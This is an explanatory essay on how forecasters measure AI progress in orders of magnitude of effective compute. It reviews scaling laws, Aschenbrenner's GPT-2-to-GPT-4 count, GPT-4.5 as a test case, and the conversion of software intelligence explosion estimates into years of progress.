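# What orders of magnitude of effective compute buy beyond human expert level

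## What is effective compute?

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It rises when a company buys more chips or its researchers find better methods. Many forecasters of AI progress expect AI systems to take over AI research at some point, and they state how far AI would advance after that in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs) of effective compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of one million.

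These forecasts start counting from systems that already do AI research about as well as human experts. The question of what a further millionfold increase in effective compute would make possible is therefore largely about abilities beyond any human's.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is its training compute.

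*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are used to predict the next token (one multiplication and one addition for each parameter), and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which took 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips 14.8 days.

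More compute improves models fairly predictably, at least as measured by cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text the model has not seen, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of these probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and at a loss of 1, about 37%.

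Kaplan and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen model size and enough data, the loss L falls as a power of the compute C:

L = (k / C)^0.05

Here k is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens. Each OOM of compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which reduces it by about 11%. Six OOMs multiply it by 10^−0.3, or almost exactly one half. The fit held over eight OOMs of compute. Such regularities are called scaling laws. Nobody has a settled explanation for them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

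A scaling law predicts loss, though, which measures how well a model guesses text, not how capable it is. A token that a whole proof depends on counts no more in the average than a comma. We can use the formula to calculate the loss of a model with a million times the compute, but not to work out whether that model could find the bug in a program or pick the experiment worth running.

### Counting better software as extra compute

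Effective compute is the product of compute and software. Davidson and Houlden use "software" to mean much more than program code in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They include learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), scaffolding (programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps) and techniques that let a model think for longer before it answers. Software progress is every improvement in AI that does not come from using more compute.

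Some AI progress is hard to measure as effective compute. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 with extra training in conversation and a convenient interface. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) see no obvious way to quantify how much progress that was. Progress that saves compute is easier to measure. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with half the FLOP, its efficiency multiplier is 2.

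Anson Ho's essay for the research institute Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains effective compute with a graph of capability against training compute. With a given set of methods, more compute produces a more capable model, so the points form a rising line. A better method shifts the whole line to the left, which means that the same capability takes less compute and the same compute produces a more capable model. Producing that more capable model with the old methods would take more compute, by exactly the factor of the shift. Ho therefore defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

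Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* has the definition that other writers usually borrow. Effective compute is the "equivalent increase in scale" that a developer would need "to match a given model performance absent innovation". The paper behind that summary, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, puts it into symbols. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the years since some reference date. Better software makes each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

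effective N = N × e^(at)  and  effective D = D × e^(bt)

The constants a and b are the rates of improvement. Physical compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6ND × e^((a+b)t), where the exponential is the software factor, which grows every year. Effective compute has no absolute size, so any figure for it is relative to the methods of a reference date.

For example, a company trains a model and later trains another on ten times as many chips for the same length of time, using 10 times the physical compute. In the meantime, its researchers have found methods that need only a tenth of the compute for the same result. The second model therefore has 10 × 10 = 100 times the effective compute of the first. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add, with one OOM from the chips and one from the software making 2 in total. If the company had not added any chips,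 its researchers would have needed a hundredfold efficiency gain to reach the same effective compute.

The same calculation applies to the real history, with bigger numbers. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, or 4.3 + 6 = 10.3 OOMs. They are wary of the 22,000 figure because it extends an estimated yearly rate over nine years, and they don't directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

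The multiplication is exact only if new software cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and Ho thinks it often does not (on his graph, the old and new lines would not be parallel). It also requires that the old software could reach the new performance with enough compute. GPT-3 handled only text, and no number of extra chips would have let it process images. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the first language model to handle images brought an infinite efficiency gain. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* raises this case and rightly calls the conclusion silly.

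### The software intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which could design better ones again, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts the possible feedback loops by what the AI systems improve: software, chip technology, or the number of chips produced. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first. AI systems find better software, which makes AI systems more capable on the same chips, and those systems continue the research. This loop is also the fastest, because training a new leading model takes about three months, whereas new chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years. Eth and Davidson use "software intelligence explosion" only for the case where progress keeps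 accelerating while the hardware stays constant. Whether that would happen is disputed, because the easy discoveries run out and experiments also need compute. Ho leans towards thinking it would not. If it did, all the growth in effective compute would have to come from more efficient software, so a gain of six OOMs would require software a million times as efficient.

Most estimates of the size start from full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's human researchers. The term is imprecise because, as Davidson and Houlden observe, a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones, and the consequences would be very different. They settle on replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which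 gives 30 × 30 = 900 times as much thinking as before. Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses another test. Research is fully automated if a company could remove all but five or ten of the humans working on AI research and progress would slow by less than 5%, once everything had had a little time to adapt.

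Greenblatt guesses that every copy of the AI researcher would be roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist. Davidson and Houlden describe their starting point inconsistently. They define it as below a system with the abilities of the best human researcher, and think it would probably lag in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. But when they discuss what their findings mean, they describe it as systems that match top human experts in all parts of AI research. If the starting point is the weaker system, a good part of the OOMs in a forecast could go toward catching up with the best humans rather than passing them.

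### How large the forecasts are

Greenblatt's median is about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation, supposing that the company goes as fast as it can. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 OOMs from that point before it reaches its limits. The two figures look alike and measure different things. The first is the progress of a single year. The second is all the progress that there is to make, however long it takes, and Davidson and Houlden say that a fair amount of guesswork went into it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the room for software improvement at about 13 OOMs in its summary and about 12 in its main text, which gives some idea of how precise such numbers are. (Forecasters also convert OOMs into years of AI progress at recent rates, at something like one OOM to the year.)

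Others expect much less. Davidson and Houlden mention Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would exceed one OOM. Ho gives about a 15% chance of five OOMs of software progress in a year, so he would consider Greenblatt's median unlikely but possible.

If Greenblatt is right, and the company trained its first fully automated researchers with 10²⁸ FLOP, as Davidson and Houlden assume, then a year later it can use the same chips to train a model that the earlier methods could have matched only with 10³⁴ FLOP. This is about 30 billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. The figure is a measure of input, because the definition of effective compute converts a level of performance into an amount of compute. Converting 10³⁴ FLOP back into a level of performance would require knowing how capable a model the earlier methods would have produced with that much compute,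 and no such model exists.

Davidson and Houlden fill this gap by assuming that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. They treat capability as an "abstract scalar", a single number for how good the systems are at AI research, and say they do not model specific abilities. The definition of effective compute is consistent with the six OOMs producing either an AI researcher slightly better than the best human one or one whose work no human could follow.

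## What did the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 buy?

We can make six OOMs more concrete by looking at what a similar number achieved in the past. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could sometimes write a few sentences that made sense. GPT-4, released in 2023, outscored most high-school students on the exams they take for college. If we know how many OOMs of effective compute separate the two models, we can describe a future gain of the same number of OOMs as another jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

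Leopold Aschenbrenner made this method famous in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and extends the count to the end of 2027. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

### Aschenbrenner's count

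Aschenbrenner takes the physical compute from Epoch AI's public estimates, which are about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He rounds the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to between 3,000 and 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

He has less evidence about algorithms, because the leading companies no longer publish their efficiency gains. The long-run trend of half an OOM a year would give 2 OOMs over the four years between the two releases. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so the difference between the two models may reflect only two years of algorithmic progress. He estimates 1 to 2 OOMs.

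Prices provide a rough check on how much algorithms contributed. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3, although a model with so much more effective compute should have had more parameters and cost more to run. From this, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms supplied about half of the gain in effective compute between the two models, though he admits the calculation is very naive. He attributes 1.5 to 2 OOMs of the gain to chips, so algorithms would have supplied about the same amount, which is near the top of his range for them.

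He gives no number for *unhobbling*, his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model give more answers like the ones they preferred. Another is chain of thought, where the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Scaffolding and tools are other examples.

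| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner describes the gains from these OOMs by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He calls such comparisons difficult and flawed, but still informative. He reasons that a second jump of the same size would probably lead to models that outperform people with PhDs and the best experts in a field.

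### From one jump to the next

The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, applies the same unit to a software intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner supposes that millions of automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. They would do ten years of work in one year, which at half an OOM a year is 5 OOMs. He expects another jump like the one from preschooler to high-school student, starting from systems that already match expert AI researchers.

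The argument needs four premises:

1. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 5 OOMs of effective compute.
2. Those OOMs produced the improvement from preschooler to high-school student.
3. Automated AI research would yield about 5 more OOMs.
4. An OOM buys as much improvement above the level of human experts as it did below it.

*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reduces the forecast for 2027 to two expectations, that another five OOMs are possible and that they will bring a comparable increase in capabilities. Expecting a comparable increase assumes both that the OOMs caused the earlier improvement and that each OOM adds the same amount of capability at any level.

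Whether AI researchers could find 5 OOMs in a year is a separate dispute. Aschenbrenner thinks the most serious obstacle is the shortage of compute for experiments. If we accept his unit, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, Greenblatt's median forecast of 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation equals 1 to 1.3 jumps. Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 OOMs equal 1 to 3.5 jumps.

Most of the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from chips, but in a software intelligence explosion they would all come from software. The division therefore also assumes that an OOM of better software improves capabilities as much as an OOM of chips did.

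### What school ages measure

A preschooler is about 4 years old and a student finishing high school about 17, so the models covered 13 years of growing up in 4 years. This fits Aschenbrenner's remark that AI develops at roughly three times the speed of a child. Another 13 years gives a 30-year-old professional, which is more or less what he expected by 2027. A further 13 years, for the software intelligence explosion, gives a 43-year-old professional. But nobody aged 43 or older is as far ahead of a 30-year-old in ability as a high-school student is ahead of a preschooler, so human ages can't measure progress past the point where the software intelligence explosion is supposed to begin.

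The scale is too loose even for the years it covers. By Aschenbrenner's figures, going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2 OOMs, nearly all from chips, and going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 2.5 to 4. A child in elementary school may be 6 or 11. If GPT-3 was like a 6-year-old, each OOM added one year of growth in the first step and about three or four in the second. If it was like an 11-year-old, the figures are three and a half years and about two. The age we choose therefore determines whether an OOM added more or less growth as the models improved.

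The models also don't have the abilities of any particular child. GPT-2 could write a paragraph about the American Civil War, which is beyond any 4-year-old, but it had trouble counting to five. Aschenbrenner explains that he chose each age by what would have been impressive from a child that old, so the ages reflect how impressed people were. A critique on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls the claim that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high-school student the first of his leaps of faith. Placing the best human researchers on the scale is no easier. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking which research tasks AI can do, points out that forecasters have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much effective compute would match them.

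Defenders can answer that the method doesn't depend on the ages. Aschenbrenner only claims that counting OOMs gives a rough, qualitative idea of what is coming, and it has often given a better one than expert judgement. When researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. The paper that introduced MATH expressed doubt that bigger models alone would get far, and machine-learning researchers predicted little progress in a survey. By the middle of 2022 the best models solved 50%, and by 2024 over 90%. Someone who assumed the next OOMs would add about as much as the last ones would have forecast this progress better than most of the field.

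That is good evidence for the method below expert level. Aschenbrenner also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's results on coding problems followed a smooth trend over six OOMs of compute. But the trend is smooth when measured by the average logarithm of the success rate, and he says himself that seeing such a trend is usually a matter of finding the right graph. We can use a straight line on such a graph to predict the next point, but we can't infer from it that each step along the line is equally useful. Models also gain more points per OOM on some tests than on others.

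Aschenbrenner's own discussion of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, gives a more specific reason to doubt that an OOM adds as much capability above expert level as below it. AlphaGo first learned by imitating games between human experts, and became better than any human only after it had played millions of games against itself. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly learned by imitating human text. The internet contains writing by children, students and professors, so a model could improve through all those levels by predicting text more accurately, but it contains nothing written by anyone better than the best human. Aschenbrenner thinks that finding an equivalent of AlphaGo's second stage for language models is the key to passing human level. If he is right, the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 went into a kind of training that could not, on its own, take a model past that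 level.

### What the count leaves out

GPT-2 and GPT-4 were also different kinds of product. GPT-2 was a raw text predictor, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of the improvement people noticed came from that extra training, which uses very little compute and is not part of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

Aschenbrenner collects several estimates of how much these changes were worth. Human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as a raw model more than 100 times its size, which is over 2 OOMs by that measure. Chain of thought can be worth more than 1 OOM on mathematics and reasoning. In a survey, Epoch AI found that scaffolding, tools and similar techniques typically gave gains of 5 to 30 times, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, on many benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of the same underlying GPT-4 on tasks that require a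 model to act on its own. The raw model completed 5%, the version OpenAI first released 20%, and a version with further training and better tools nearly 40%.

These figures can't be added together, because each depends on what the testers measured. For example, people can prefer a polite answer to a clever one. Aschenbrenner judges that unhobbling was at least roughly as important as the chips and algorithms he counts.

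This matters when we divide one forecast by another. Davidson and Houlden include fine-tuning and scaffolding in software, so their OOMs should cover unhobbling gains, whereas Aschenbrenner's exclude them. If unhobbling contributed the equivalent of 2 OOMs, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 6.5 to 8 OOMs in total, and six OOMs would produce a bit less than one such jump. If it contributed as much as everything else together, the jump took 9 to 12 OOMs, and six would produce between half and two thirds of one.

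Aschenbrenner avoids this mismatch because he expects new unhobbling gains on top of his 5 OOMs. But his comparison then holds only if automated researchers find as much unhobbling as humans found between 2019 and 2023. That seems doubtful, because a company can turn a text predictor into a useful assistant only once.

By the time AI systems can do all the work of a research company, they will already have the tools, memory and working habits that Aschenbrenner found missing in GPT-4. He concedes that the gains from such additions are probably finite.

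### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, came close to a test of one more OOM of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. OpenAI published no compute figure, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports outside estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, from perhaps five times the parameters and twice the data. The half-step in the name also suggests a tenfold increase, because OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole GPT number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the model was at the "next order of magnitude" and that the returns to scaling had not fallen.

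On Aschenbrenner's scale, this should have been easy to notice. One OOM of chips plus two years of better algorithms is about 2 OOMs, between a third and a half of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That corresponds to four to six years of growing up, enough for a high-school student to become a college graduate.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o, its general-purpose predecessor, and with o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train o3-mini to think at length before it replies.

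| Score (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025) collects reactions from the first days. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, called the model "mostly a nothing burger" within hours of its release. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who take the possibility of rapid progress very seriously, pushed back their forecasts for when advanced AI will arrive. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts, and the public preferred GPT-4's answer on four of them. OpenAI's own testers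 chose GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o in only 57% to 63% of comparisons.

GPT-4.5's defenders thought people were comparing it with the wrong models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* blames the disappointment mainly on the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. GPT-4o had benefited from two years of improvements in post-training, and reasoning models had raised expectations again. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the essay fits a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which were released within eight months of each other and differed mainly in compute. GPT-4.5 falls on or above that trend. This is the best evidence that scaling had not stopped working, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-4.5 probably also had better post-training than the Llama models, which would raise its scores regardless of pretraining.

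Earlier steps may also have been less obvious than people remember. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Karpathy recalling a hackathon where participants struggled to find clear examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. In Mowshowitz's collection, Nathan Labenz recalls that testers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 only 70% of the time.

So GPT-4.5 probably kept up with the scaling trend. The result is a bigger problem for the school comparison, because a model can stay on trend for an OOM while many of its users struggle to say what has improved.

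Reasoning training was worth many OOMs of pretraining for some tasks and nothing for others. In the scores above, o3-mini is far ahead of GPT-4.5 on competition mathematics but far behind even GPT-4o on factual questions. No single figure fits these scores, including Epoch AI's estimate that the new training methods let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, a gain of 1 OOM. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said in remarks reported by Axios that pretraining still worked but was not the best use of compute in 2025.

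### The forecast for 2027

The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI’s Most Dangerous Secrets?* quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting AI systems to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that they could do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. He also expected models to beat GPQA within a generation or two. The best model then scored about 60%, and people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. As the table shows, o3-mini reached 79.7% within a year.

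By late 2026 his forecast looked good to many observers. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt writing in the New Yorker that AI had come to outperform even people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, though the quoted passage names no test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress, and so had Todd when he extrapolated existing trends.

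The automated AI researcher had not arrived by November 2026. That month Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of full automation of AI research during 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, which has a similar timetable to Aschenbrenner's, and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

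Abilities kept closer to Aschenbrenner's schedule than physical compute did. His trend of half an OOM a year implies about 1.25 OOMs more physical compute in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI found that most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is under half an OOM. Companies trained some much larger models, but those were not always the best.

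Much of the difference came from reasoning training, which Aschenbrenner had anticipated as a form of "unhobbling". Based on an experiment with the board game Hex, he suggested that letting models think for 10,000 times as long might be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining. He correctly predicted that unhobbling would bring a large gain, but he had not been able to quantify that part of his forecast.

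## What is a year of AI progress worth?

Forecasters can measure the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 by the four years between their releases, which avoids debating whether a model is comparable to a preschooler. A year of AI progress is how much AI improved in one year of some past period, with compute and software both growing at that period's rates. If AI systems improve as much in one calendar year as they did in the previous three, they have made three years of progress in one.

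The main result of Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper is that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They give about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. For less than four months, the chances fall to about 40% and 10%. They think 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a major change in how AI works. They trust the broad picture more than the numbers, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

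### Converting OOMs into years

The conversion needs one number, the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Davidson and Houlden use 10, so each year is one OOM, three years are a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold one. For any other growth factor g:

years of progress = OOMs / log₁₀(g)

Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, uses a 15-fold increase in effective compute per year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At that rate, 6 OOMs take 5.1 years, which fits his median of about five years of progress in the first year after full automation.

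METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a newer figure for software alone, which is fivefold growth a year as of January 2026. METR describes the inputs as educated guesses from other forecasting models and from asking around. If compute also grew fivefold a year, effective compute was growing 25-fold a year.

| Source of the rate | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years in 6 OOMs |
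|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 10× | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Greenblatt | 15× | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| METR's software rate, doubled in OOMs to include compute | 25× | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Differences in the annual growth rate compound. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by almost 12 OOMs in ten years, which leaves about 60 times as much as growing 10-fold a year would.

Davidson and Houlden's median must be a little above three years, because their unrounded probability of at least three years is 57%. Greenblatt's forecast of five years is higher but well inside their range. The two forecasts differ more in OOMs than in years, because Greenblatt counts more effective compute growth in each year.

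### How much of a year is software?

A software intelligence explosion involves no new chips, so the conversion also depends on software's share of past progress, which Davidson and Houlden assume is half. If effective compute grew 10 times a year, software and chips each multiplied it by about 3.2 a year, or half an OOM. Three years of total progress are 3 OOMs, which would take six years from software alone. So the 60% is the chance that AI systems do more than six years' worth of software research in one year.

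On these assumptions, six years of software progress is only 3 OOMs, though it is easy to mistake it for 6. Davidson and Houlden illustrate what an explosion could produce by borrowing Greenblatt's estimate for a millionfold increase (6 OOMs), which is six years of total progress or twelve of software. That is twice the amount of progress to which they give a 60% chance.

The general rule is:

years of total progress = years of software progress × software's share of past progress

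The headline figure assumes that software accounts for half of total progress, but other counts give it a smaller share. Ho and colleagues' estimates for 2014 to 2023 attribute 4.3 of 10.3 OOMs to algorithms, or 42%, which would make six years of software progress worth 2.5 years of total progress. Aschenbrenner's count from GPT-2 to GPT-4 attributes between a fifth and a bit over a third to algorithms, which would make it 1.2 to 2.2 years. Both counts define software more narrowly than Davidson and Houlden do, so one half seems reasonable, though it is still a judgement.

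The assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress affects some parts of the forecast more than others. One input is a survey of five researchers, who estimated how much faster overall AI progress would go once AI did the research. The geometric mean of their answers was 5 times. Davidson and Houlden double this to get a software speed-up of 10 times, then halve it when they convert back to total progress, so the assumed share cancels out. A simple economic model gives them a software speed-up of 15 times directly, so the assumed share fully affects its conversion into total progress.

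The headline also leaves out new chips. If a company kept adding compute at the old rate during that year, the chips would contribute another half-year of progress, and more if they let the AI researchers run extra experiments.

### Doublings of what?

Checking the forecast requires converting years into doublings. Davidson and Houlden measure software progress in two ways. The more familiar is training efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given capability halves. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that it doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shorten this to 6 months because the estimate excludes improvements made after pretraining.

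The other measure is equivalent parallel labour, which counts software as having doubled when the improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency is worth more than one such doubling, because a company can use the saved compute to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings of parallel labour, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which gives a doubling time of 3 months.

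Three years of total progress, all of it from software, can therefore be three different numbers of doublings:

| What doubles | Calculation | Doublings | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 3 years at 10× a year | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Training efficiency | 6 software years, doubling every 6 months | 12 | about 4,000-fold |
| Equivalent parallel labour | 6 software years, doubling every 3 months | 24 | about 17-million-fold |

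Three years of progress is 3 OOMs of effective compute, or 10 doublings, but it is 24 doublings of parallel labour. The simulation advances by doublings of parallel labour, and the pace of progress can change with each one, so a calculation with only 10 steps would understate how far progress could speed up or slow down.

The smaller discrepancy, between 10 and 12, comes from the annual rate. Software that doubles every six months improves by a factor of 4 a year, and if compute contributes equally, effective compute grows by a factor of 16 a year instead of 10. A footnote in the Forethought paper uses this higher rate, four doublings of effective compute a year, to convert the room left for improvement. The 6 to 16 OOMs of room equal 20 to 53 doublings, but Davidson and Houlden first convert them to 6 to 16 years, at one OOM a year, and then convert the years to doublings at four a year.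 This gives 24 to 64 doublings, about a fifth more than the direct conversion.

Years are a safer unit than doublings here, because six years of software progress is six years whether we count it as 12 doublings or 24, as long as we measure past and future progress the same way.

### What went into a past year

Greenblatt points out that his five years of progress are what human researchers would have achieved in five years if their numbers and compute had kept growing as usual. A fixed team on fixed hardware would achieve much less in that time. If software supplied half of past progress, then without new chips at most 2.5 years of progress would remain. The true figure is probably lower, because past software progress also depended on larger teams and more experiments.

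The *Takeoff Forecast* accompanying Lifland and Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario uses a smaller unit of progress. For each milestone, the forecasters estimate how many years humans would take to reach the next one without help from AI and with only software improving. If software supplied half of past progress, two of these years equal roughly one year of total progress, so ten years in this forecast may equal five in a forecast that counts total progress.

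Greenblatt also warns against counting the same acceleration twice. Suppose AI systems match an AI company's median employee at the start of 2027 and can fully automate its research a year later, and that help from AI made progress in 2027 three times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That year's improvement was worth three years of progress at the old rate. If a forecaster expects 2028 to bring five years of progress at the old rate, AI systems should improve 5/3, or about 1.7, times as much as they did in 2027. A forecaster who forgot the acceleration in 2027 would expect them to improve five times as much.

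We could avoid the correction by comparing 2028 with 2027 directly, but we would then need to know how much AI had already sped up the research in 2027. This matters more for later baselines. Davidson and Houlden use 2020 to 2024 as their baseline, and in a version of their model that starts from the AI of 2025, they put the initial boost from AI at only 10%. A baseline from the last year before full automation would probably need a much larger correction for AI's contribution.

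### Years have got bigger

AI also progressed faster in some past years than in others. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score at each date, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit these scores better than one line. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before then and by 15.5 points per year afterward.

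Three years of progress are therefore about 25 points at the earlier rate and 46 at the later one. Davidson and Houlden's baseline, 2020 to 2024, falls mostly before the change. Averaging the two rates over the part of that period with data gives about 10 points a year, or 30 in three years. Someone who reads their forecast in 2026 and pictures the last three years is imagining about 1.5 times as much progress as the baseline implies.

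Only 17 models set a new best score in this dataset, so the estimates are rough. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The change could have come any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines beat one in 90% of cases by one standard test and in about 80% by a stricter one. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve. If progress followed one, each year's gain would be larger than the last, so no past year would be typical.

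Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with data up to September 2026, sorting the models by type instead of date. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Three years of progress would add 42 points at the faster rate and 18 at the slower one.

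Growth in METR's time horizon supports the same conclusion. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, reports that time horizons grew by about 3.3 times a year on METR's older trend and about 10 times a year on its newer one. Over three years, the older rate would multiply the time horizon by about 35 and the newer rate by 1,000. The post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The fast years would then be an exception and a poor baseline for forecasts.

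Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) tests four measures of AI capability for acceleration, including ECI, time horizons and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress on ECI and some of the other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived.

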